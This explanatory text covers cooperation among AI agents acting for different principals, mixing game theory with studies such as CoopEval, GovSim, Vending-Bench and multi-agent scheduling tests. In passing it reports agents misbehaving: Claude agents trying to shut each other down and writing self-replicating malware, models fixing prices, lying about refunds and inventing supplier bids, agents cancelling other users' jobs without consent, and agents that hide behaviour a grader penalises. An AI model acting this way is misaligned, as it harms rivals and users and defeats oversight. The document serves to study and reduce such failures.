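A designer can also make an agent care directly about how others fare. Suppose agent A maximises its own payoff plus *a* times B's. In the prisoner's dilemma above, its scores become:

| | A cooperates | A defects |
|---|---|---|
| **B cooperates** | 2 + 2*a* | 3 |
| **B defects** | 3*a* | 1 + *a* |

In both rows, cooperating scores higher once *a* exceeds 1/2, because A always loses 1 point by cooperating and B gains 2. In general, such an agent makes a sacrifice when *a* is greater than its own loss divided by the other agent's gain.

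Maya's assistant can apply the same test to the consulting room. Taking the afternoon loses Maya 2 points and saves Tom 8, so her assistant should yield if its weight on Tom's payoff is above 1/4. Tom's assistant would have to give up 8 points to save Maya 2, so it would yield only if it weighted Maya's payoff more than four times as heavily as Tom's. If both assistants use any weight between 1/4 and 4, they agree that Maya should take the afternoon. A modest weight is therefore enough to secure the most important compromises, in which a small sacrifice brings a large benefit.

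But Maya may not want her assistant to be generous on her behalf. If it gives Tom's payoff a weight she never approved, the 2 points she loses are agency loss, even though the total rises. The principal should therefore choose the weight.

An agent that is generous unconditionally can also be exploited. An agent with a weight above 1/2 cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma even when it knows the other agent will defect. Its principal then gets 0, which is less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Similarly, if Maya's assistant yields whenever Tom would lose enough, Tom's assistant has a reason to exaggerate his loss every time. One defence is to cooperate only with agents that cooperate in return, which repeated play and similar arrangements make possible.

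Giving every agent the same concern for others does not always solve the problem. Suppose agents A and B each have one job to run, and can use either server P, which is close to A, or server Q, which is close to B. A job costs 2 if it has a server to itself and 4 if it shares one, plus 3 if it runs on the distant server. The total cost is lowest, at 4, when each agent uses its nearby server. But if they start with A on Q and B on P, each job costs 2 + 3 = 5, for a total of 10.

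If A moves to P alone, its cost falls from 5 to 4, but B now has to share and its cost rises from 5 to 7. A selfish A moves anyway. B then moves to Q, where its cost falls to 2, and the pair have reached the best arrangement. An A that cares about B's costs stays where it is if *a* is above 1/2, because moving would lower its own cost by 1 but raise B's by 2. B stays for the same reason. Their consideration for each other has turned a bad arrangement into a Nash equilibrium, which they could escape by agreeing to move together.

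Games like this, in which each resource becomes more costly as more agents use it, are congestion games. Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2010 how bad the worst equilibrium can be when costs rise linearly and every agent gives the others' costs a weight of *a*. Its total cost can be as much as

(5 + 4*a*) / (2 + *a*)

times the lowest possible total. This is 2.5 for selfish agents and 3 for agents that care about others as much as themselves. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, explain that one agent's move can affect many others, so considerate agents put up with more arrangements than selfish ones would. For the same reason, their best equilibrium can be better. Chen and colleagues proved that it costs at most 2/(1 + *a*) times the lowest total, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as *a* rises from 0 to 1.

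These worst-case limits do not predict typical outcomes. In some congestion games, altruism improves even the worst case. When every agent chooses a single machine from the same set, the limit is 4/(3 + *a*), which falls from 1.33 for selfish agents (*a* = 0) to 1 for fully altruistic ones (*a* = 1). Designers who want considerate agents should also give them a way to change their choices together.

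### One agent for two principals with different beliefs

So far each principal has had its own agent. If two principals shared one instead, they would have to decide in advance how it should weigh their interests. They could give each principal a fixed weight and have the agent maximise the weighted sum of their payoffs. The economist John Harsanyi showed that when the principals have the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy takes this form. Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal policy may not take this form when their beliefs differ.

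In his example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them gets a payoff of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this policy.

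No robot with fixed weights can carry it out. If Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. Above 2/3, she always gets the whole cake, and below 1/3, Bob does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two of these choices, but one principal still expects at most 20.

A Pareto-optimal agent has to shift its weights as it learns. If *o* is everything it has observed so far, it should choose the action that maximises

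*w*₁ P₁(*o*) E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ P₂(*o*) E₂[*U*₂].

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights, P₁(*o*) is the probability the first principal assigned to those observations, and E₁[*U*₁] is that principal's expected payoff under its own beliefs. The second principal's terms are defined the same way. With equal starting weights, a red cake shifts the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's from 1:1 to 9:1, so Alice gets everything. If each had been only 60% sure, the ratio would have shifted to 3:2 and the robot would still have split the cake. Both would have preferred the split, since the bet would have been worth only 18 to each of them.

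The agent in effect settles bets between its principals, and over time it favours the one whose beliefs better predict its observations. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) suggests that making these bets explicit could lead to contracts that both sides prefer. The argument depends on the principals still being willing to honour the contract once they know who won. Bob, who expected 27 and received nothing, may not be willing.

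The bet also benefits the principals only in their own expectations. The payoffs add up to 30 whatever colour the cake turns out to be, compared with 40 from an even split, so an outsider with any single set of beliefs would expect the bet to lower the total. It can still be Pareto-optimal because Alice and Bob each judge it by their own forecast of the colour, though they cannot both be right. Whether a designer should build an agent that exploits such disagreements depends on whether respecting the principals' beliefs matters more than the payoffs they will receive.

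The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice has not, she should learn from him first. Critch suggests she might even give up some of her weight in exchange for the information. Both also have reasons to misreport what they believe and want, which the theorem does not address.

### What training encourages

A language model's willingness to yield depends on its instructions and training, not on a single weight like *a* that someone sets. Researchers working with simpler agents sometimes set the weight directly. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and added part of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that without some such change, agents that learn separately in one-shot social dilemmas tend to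 end up defecting.

Early language models were more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but more recent models are less forgiving than the early ones. Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which found that training models to reason makes them less cooperative and more inclined to free-ride. Tewolde and colleagues also tested six recent models on four one-shot social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as above. All six defected every time, whether they were large or small and whether or not they reasoned before answering, so switching reasoning off is not enough to restore cooperation.

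Defecting is the best move for an agent that cares only about its own payoff and will never meet its partner again, and the models mostly justified their choices in terms of self-interest. These results are better evidence of how models pursue a selfish goal than of how they would act for a user who wants to be considerate. Other researchers have made models more cooperative by giving them a prosocial persona, prompting them to think about the long term, or training them on moral decisions. Tewolde and colleagues object that all these methods depend on users and developers choosing to apply them, and that a developer who doesn't can profit from other developers' use of them.

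Anderson describes the incentives that different kinds of multi-agent training create. Cooperative training rewards agents for working well under a directing agent. This encourages them to defer and to communicate in few words, and the shorthand they develop may be hard for people to read. Relative-performance training rewards each agent according to how much it seems to have contributed. This encourages agents to free-ride, claim credit for others' work and hide their own so that other agents can't copy it. Research agents that can see one another's code, for example, might start disguising their best ideas.

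Anderson argues that competitive training, by rewarding agents for beating others, encourages them to exploit rivals and gain power over them. It may also tie agents more closely to their current goal, making them harder to correct. This argument rests mostly on incentives, but Anthropic has seen agents defend their goals fiercely. When it gave several Claude agents conflicting instructions about which programming language to convert a shared codebase into, they tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. Anderson warns that penalising such behaviour with an automated grader may not stop it, because an agent that still earns a reward for the behaviour has a reason to learn to hide it.

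The Claude models in Vending-Bench, a set of simulated business tests run by Andon Labs, give the clearest example of training that changed how agents treat others. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) states that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and frequently threatened a price war against sellers that broke an agreement. Anderson is therefore wrong that the cartels disappeared once Anthropic changed the training for this model. Andon Labs no longer found the other misconduct, such as lying about refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a rival's prices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published on the same day, reports only that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour described for other recent models, and it does not mention cartels.

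According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 made less money without the training because it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. The model was more honest but also easier to exploit, much like the generous agent in the prisoner's dilemma.

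The training may not explain all of this. Opus 4.8 also often left its vending machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run, which has little to do with trusting others. It did much better at a lower reasoning setting, but still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's memory and made it forget earlier events. A fair test would compare two copies of one model that differ only in whether they received the training that Anthropic removed.

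It is also unclear how far the tests measure a willingness to treat others well. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, and when it declined to collude, it seemed motivated more by the risk of a penalty than by ethics. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, asks whether a model that knows it is playing a game should treat lying to a supplier like lying to a rival in the board game Diplomacy. It also argues that keeping a model naive about dishonest agents won't work in the long run, because the model needs to recognise their tricks without using them.

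Anthropic has said that it is working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model honest, but the next results were not encouraging. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that, over a simulated year, Claude Opus 5 earned a record average balance of $11,182 and invented bids from suppliers.

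## Arrangements that make cooperation pay for selfish agents

Designers can change the rules of the game so that each selfish agent earns more by cooperating, instead of training the agents to be considerate. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

The four arrangements below change what a selfish agent should choose. Talking beforehand doesn't help, and neither does a third party that only recommends moves, because defecting still earns an agent one more point.

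### Repetition

Suppose that after each round there is a probability *δ* of another round between the same two agents. Each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. While both keep cooperating, each expects a total of

2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*).

An agent that defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when

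2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2.

Defecting gains the agent 1 point in the current round and loses it 1 point in every later round. When *δ*, the probability of another round, is 1/2, the agent expects one later round on average, so the gain and the loss cancel. When *δ* is 0.8, cooperating earns an expected 10 points and defecting earns 7.

The agents must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would defect in that round, because no one could punish them afterward. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

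Under permanent punishment, a single mistake also ends cooperation for good. A milder strategy, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. It did very well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and with these payoffs it has the same threshold of 1/2 for sustaining cooperation. Rival sellers can use the same punishments to maintain a cartel.

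### Reputation

On a large platform, an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice, but new partners may be able to see a record of its past behaviour. If every future partner sees a defection and responds by defecting, the defector gains 1 point now and loses 1 in each later round, as before, so the threshold is again 1/2.

It is hard to decide what the record should contain. Suppose A defects against a known cheat to punish it. If A's record shows only its own moves, its next partner cannot tell why A defected and may punish A in turn. A could protect its record by cooperating with the cheat, but the cheat would then go unpunished.

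One solution is to give each agent a standing, which starts out good and turns bad only if the agent defects against a partner in good standing. This rule takes more information to apply, because an agent judging a defection has to know the standing of the defector's partner at the time, which depends on how that partner had treated others.

### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that receives information or authority from several agents and acts by a stated rule. The sealed environment for selling inventions only held information, whereas the mediator here chooses moves for the agents that delegate to it. Its rule is public. If both agents delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects on that agent's behalf. Agent A's payoffs are then:

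| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never does worse than A's other choices, and it beats defecting when B also delegates. This works in a single round, without any records. But the mediator must not cooperate on A's behalf when only A delegates, because B could then defect and take 3, leaving A with 0.

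### Contracts

Suppose instead that the agents sign a contract under which a lone defector pays *x* to the cooperator. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *x* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *x* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when *x* is more than 1. With *x* = 1.5, the payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
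| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now the dominant choice, and if both agents cooperate, neither pays anything. The contract should take effect only if both sign. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments each player promises without the other's consent do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

A contract also needs payoffs that agents can transfer. Money works, but an object of sentimental value may not, because the giver may lose far more than the recipient gains.

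### Programs that read each other

Software agents have a further option, because one program can read another before either acts. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets each player submit a program instead of a move. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and get 2. A player that switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The two programs are therefore a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. He proves that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

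Requiring an exact match is fragile because adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the programs defect against each other, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) instead look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and they never cooperate with a program that defects.

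Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. Let *S* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If *S* were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make *S* true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *S*, and both programs cooperate. A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, but the result still holds if that length is large enough.

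The programs can also simulate each other, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), simulations can multiply when there are three players. If each one cooperates without checking with a small probability, again *ε*, and otherwise simulates the other two players, it starts 2 − 2*ε* new simulations on average. DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme prevents this with a shared random signal.

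Language models can partly understand strategies written as code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when every identifier was scrambled. Predicting how a program will react to one's own code is harder. In a second experiment, agents rewrote their programs after seeing their opponents' previous versions, and agents told to deceive did not score much higher than their opponents.

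A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, which other agents usually cannot see or interpret. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore models agents that have only partial information about each other, such as that they belong to the same model family. In its simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that even a single score for how similar two agents are can lead language models to cooperate.

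### Testing the four arrangements

*CoopEval* is the first study to compare the four arrangements using the same AI agents. Tewolde and colleagues begin by proving that if every player prefers an outcome to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, each arrangement has an equilibrium that gives the players the payoffs of that outcome. In this new equilibrium, players would also be willing to carry out any threats they had made. For repetition and reputation, the result requires a high enough chance of another round, and reputation records must include the histories of past partners.

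In theory, then, all four arrangements can sustain cooperation. To see whether they do so in practice, the team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The six models made more than 50,000 decisions in four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs used here.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, which drives both down to 2.
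- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or put it in a pot, which grows by half and is shared equally. Each point contributed returns only 0.5 to the player that gave it.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with another, which decides whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does.

The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels, although in one published transcript Gemini still identified the game as a prisoner's dilemma. In the repetition and reputation conditions, the chance of another round was 0.8 and agents saw the last three rounds. In the mediation and contract conditions, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the group voted, and each agent then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

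The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 is what agents get if all defect and 1 what they get if all cooperate.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' histories | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
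| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

With no arrangement, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated. It cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point about 80% of the time.

Contracts did best on average, but their lead came mainly from the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts performed similarly, and in the trust game repetition did best. Repetition may work less well with three players because an agent that punishes one free-rider by withholding its contribution also hurts the third player.

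Agents were fairly good at writing the rules. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. In the trust game, every model except Claude managed this only 50–67% of the time. One good proposal was often enough because the group could vote for it. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to the mediator that had won the vote, which lowered the average for mediation.

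Contracts divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. Claude's score varied widely between runs, but an arrangement with high total gains can still leave one principal with a poor result.

### Why selection raised cooperation

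Users may switch to models that earn more. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and increased the shares of those with higher payoffs over 1,000 steps. Each model's behaviour stayed the same. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition, and to almost exactly 1 under mediation and contracts.

The average score rose under selection because the arrangements lower the scores of uncooperative models. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o scored 0.24, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored over 0.85. As GPT-4o's share shrank, the remaining models met more partners that also delegated to the mediator, and their scores rose too. With no arrangement, GPT-4o scored lowest because it cooperated with defectors, and the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as GPT-4o disappeared.

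The simulation selected only among six existing models, none built to exploit the arrangements. Cooperation might be less stable if developers could profit from designing such a model. The team did not run the simulation for reputation, where partners change every round and the method does not apply.

### Why fuller records did not help

According to the theorem, reputation works best when agents can see the histories of their partners' past partners, but the models did worse with this information. About two thirds of the drop in the average came from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the information helped in some settings and hurt in others. It helped when the records covered two rounds instead of three, and also when the chance of another round was 0.9. The evidence that this information does harm is therefore weaker than it appears from the averages.

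Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories poorly, and note that people also tend to judge reputations by simple rules. *The Memory Curse* (2026) supports the idea that long histories are a problem for models. It tested seven open-weight models in repeated social dilemmas, showed them between 0 and 80 past rounds, and found that longer histories reduced cooperation. Fuller reputation records are also harder to read, because each past game comes with another agent's history.

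The models defected 80–100% of the time against partners whose records showed they had just defected. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a clean record benefited an agent little. Shortening the expected game also made reputation more effective, although in theory it should weaken the incentive to cooperate. The models do not seem to have followed anything like the standing rule, and an explicit rule for judging past defections might help more than extra history.

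### What the arrangements leave unsolved

The theorem guarantees that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that agents will reach it. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every arrangement. If B always defects, A gains nothing by cooperating in a repeated game, by being the only one to delegate to a mediator, or by signing a contract that B has not signed. When programs can read each other, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

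Contracts also need enforcement. In *CoopEval*, the software made the payments automatically. Elsewhere, as *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out, an outside authority has to know what the agents agreed before it can intervene. Running an arrangement may also cost money, and *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most comparisons leave this cost out.

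Whoever writes the mediator's rule may write it to suit themselves. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a fight among Anthropic's Claude agents over a shared codebase. Some of them proposed and ran a performance tournament, and the losers stood down, but the winner had chosen measures that favoured itself. The survey also reports a better result from a marketplace of 18 agents, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade outperformed costly sanctions and a court that checked complaints. The marketplace's designers concluded that preventing defection works better than punishing it.

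### Sharing a renewable resource

Agents may also share a resource that shrinks if they use too much of it. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim to study this. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if less than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. The agents can therefore take a total of 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without depleting the lake.

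Even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back when the interaction repeats. If the other four take 10 tons each, the fifth could take the remaining 60 tons at once and end the fishery, but it would get 120 tons by taking 10 a month for a year.

Most of the 15 models tested did not act on this. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for 12 months in 53.3% of runs across this scenario and two similar ones about pasture and pollution. Many of the smaller models exhausted it in the first month. Preventing the better models from talking increased overuse by 22%. Adding a selfish newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents cut the survival rate to 33.3%, since the others could argue with it but not limit its catch.

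Piatti and colleagues also told agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, which extended survival by four months on average. They present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which an agent asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But the message also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many had struggled to work out, so knowing the limit may have helped as much as the moral argument.

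Follow-up studies have changed who holds power over the resource. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) added elected leaders, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gave one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let agents write laws as short programs, which took effect if a majority approved. Each agent needed 7 tons a month from the lake to survive. When the lake could supply enough for everyone, 75% of groups with lawmaking lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without it, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

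Lawmaking hardly helped when the lake could sustain only 28 tons a month and the five agents needed 35. Only 2.5% of groups succeeded. Agents often proposed laws that expelled a member but rarely passed them. In a separate test with one such law, 8% of votes were in favour when the expulsion was immediate and the agents saw who would be expelled, compared with 55% when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, approved its own expulsion laws 85% of the time when they removed another agent and 3% of the time when they removed itself.

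The theorem in *CoopEval* does not apply here, because it covers only outcomes that every player prefers, and the expelled agent loses. Giving the group a reserve of 100 tons raised the success rate to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs. Allowing longer reasoning raised the success rate by the same amount, but every group that succeeded this way had expelled an agent.

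## Separate agents for separate users

Designers can avoid some of these dilemmas by having a single agent, called a coordinator, take every user's request and decide for the whole group. Paliskara and colleagues measured what users lose when each has a separate agent instead. They tested five models on 77 scenarios in four settings, comparing a coordinator with a team whose agents could message each other and a silent team whose agents could not. The agents on a team had no common goal, and each began with only its own user's request.

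The table gives the coordinator's and the talking team's results for two Claude models. The first four rows show percentages of the best achievable outcome. The last row shows the percentage of runs that honoured one user's special request.

| Task | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Sharing test machines before a software release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
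| Booking urgent patients, facts spread over several calls | 70 | 85 | 45 | 60 |
| Booking urgent patients, all facts in one call | 71 | 83 | 85 | 89 |
| Ordering a group meal or booking a trip | 44 | 88 | 37 | 75 |

### A shared computing budget

In one scenario, four researchers share a one-night budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model produces), but their 92 jobs need 288 million. Nadia has 40 tests for a launch review on Monday and wants to run as many as possible. Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar can do without some of his 40 routine checks, and Rosa's large build can wait until Friday. One sensible plan is to run all of Nadia's tests, which need 72 million tokens, and five of Viktor's runs, which need 5.4 million each, for a total of 99 million.

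All the jobs start automatically. If no agent intervenes, they run at the same time and use up the budget in about five hours, before any of them has finished. Across the 25 budget scenarios, silent teams of Opus 5 agents reached only 7% of the optimum.

Many agents did nothing even when they could talk. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. Larger teams also scored lower. Paliskara and colleagues link this to low participation, late starts and, above all, tokens used on jobs that never finished. They suggest that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

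Other agents intervened too freely. The software let any agent cancel any job, and agents built on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than others of the same scenario, so an agent can raise the total by overriding people it does not work for. These counts depend on a Claude model's judgement of consent, which the researchers did not check against human judgement.

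Nobody had asked the agents to maximise their team's total, so a low score could partly reflect loyalty to individual users. But loyalty cannot explain the tokens used on unfinished jobs, because those tokens helped no one.

### When messages did not help

In the clinic setting, the calendar is full, so an agent with an urgent patient has to rebook someone who has a routine appointment. Each caller has a separate agent, and the facts that make a case urgent may come from different callers. In one case, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls only to postpone next week's blood test. His daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has just started an antibiotic. The antibiotic interacts with warfarin, so he needs the test today.

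When callers scattered the facts like this, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded with 57% of urgent patients, compared with 93% for the coordinator. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the teams succeeded with 93% and the coordinator with 97%. By contrast, in 80% of the scattered cases where Opus 5 teams failed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

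Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81.0% of patients when they could not send messages and 69.5% when they could. Qwen3.8-max also did better without messages, and only GPT-5.6-terra clearly benefited from them. Agents that could not send messages could still leave notes on a patient's record, where the next agent to handle that patient would see them. The budget task had no shared notes, which may help explain why removing messages hurt results much more there. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish why messaging made the clinic results worse.

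In the group orders, messages often arrived too late. In one scenario, Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks his colleagues not to spend their shared dinner budget on expensive gluten-free dishes for him, because two cheap sides will do. He has already decided to concede, so the agents only have to respect his decision. Across all such scenarios, teams nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order (94–99% of completed orders, depending on the model). But only 47–67% of the time did that agent have the request in view when it ordered. It honoured 56–68% of the requests it had in view and 19–36% of those it did not.

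### Leads and priority rules

For the budget task, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own to protect. This raised scores at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. The comparison is not quite fair, because the lead was told to spend tokens where they did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

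A lead without clear instructions can make a team's results worse. In the hardest release scenario, four software fixes needed 130 minutes on a test machine that was free for only 105, so at least one had to wait. The table shows the value of the fixes each team released, as a percentage of the best plan's value.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Team | 65 | 55 |
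| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team that knows the release manager's priority order | 97 | 67 |
| The same, with a rule that the last fix drops out | 83 | 95 |
| Team with a lead, the priority order and an immediate cut | 95 | 96 |

Knowing the order was enough for Opus 5, while Sonnet 5 also needed a rule about who should drop out. Each of the last three rows is based on only four or five runs, so small differences between them mean little.

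In the clinic teams, instructions that included a stricter duty to find a same-day appointment also raised Opus 5's success rate, from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator, which did not have these instructions, reached 84.3%. In the group orders, giving a lead sole control of the checkout hardly helped, but blocking the checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages worked much better. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders with this block, 73% met the request, compared with 46% in reruns without it.

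### The case against a single coordinator

A coordinator needs access to everyone's information, so one mistake or security breach could expose the whole group. The coordinator ordering the group dinner had files on every colleague's health, while each agent on a team had only its own user's notes. A coordinator also has to keep track of which facts it may use for one person but not reveal to another.

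The coordinator's decisions also depend on what users tell it. Rosa admitted that her build could wait, and the coordinator could safely rely on her message because the researchers had scripted it. A real user who expected the coordinator to rank jobs by urgency would have a reason to exaggerate. A coordinator might therefore do worse with competing users than it did in these tests. This does not show that teams of separate agents are better, because their users could exaggerate too.

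Someone also has to decide whose work matters. The researchers gave each job a value, which let them calculate the best plan, but people who share a resource may not agree on such values. The most valuable plan can also be very uneven. To measure this, Paliskara and colleagues used the Jain index. If *x*ᵢ is the share of user *i*'s possible value that the plan delivers, and there are *n* users, the index is

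(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)² / (*n*(*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²)).

The fairness index is 1 when everyone does equally well and 1/*n* when one user gets everything. Running all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's runs would give her 100% of her possible value and him about 82% of his, because his first runs provide most of the value. Omar and Rosa would get nothing, and the index would be 0.49. An even split would give each user 25 million tokens, far too few to finish Rosa's build.

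Opus 5 spread its results more evenly across users than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did. The choice of model therefore affects how fairly a resource is divided, even if nobody gives the model a rule about fairness. Under a coordinator, Omar would have no agent of his own to object.

The clinic tests may also overstate how well the coordinator performs, because the researchers selected scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle well. Even the coordinator fell well short of the best plan in the budget task. A team whose lead follows an agreed priority order keeps an advocate for each user and makes the lead responsible for deciding.

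### What people gain by delegating

A separate agent can also benefit people other than its user. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players did not know each other's values. Every person played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's draft moves, and a delegate made moves for the player. Players chose each turn whether to use the help.

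Groups without AI in an earlier study achieved 53.7% of the largest possible total gains. Groups with access to delegates achieved 8.4 percentage points more, while advisors and coaches made little difference. The delegate result is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the three comparisons (*p* = 0.10). The gain per person, 2.8 points or a third of the group's gain, is also uncertain.

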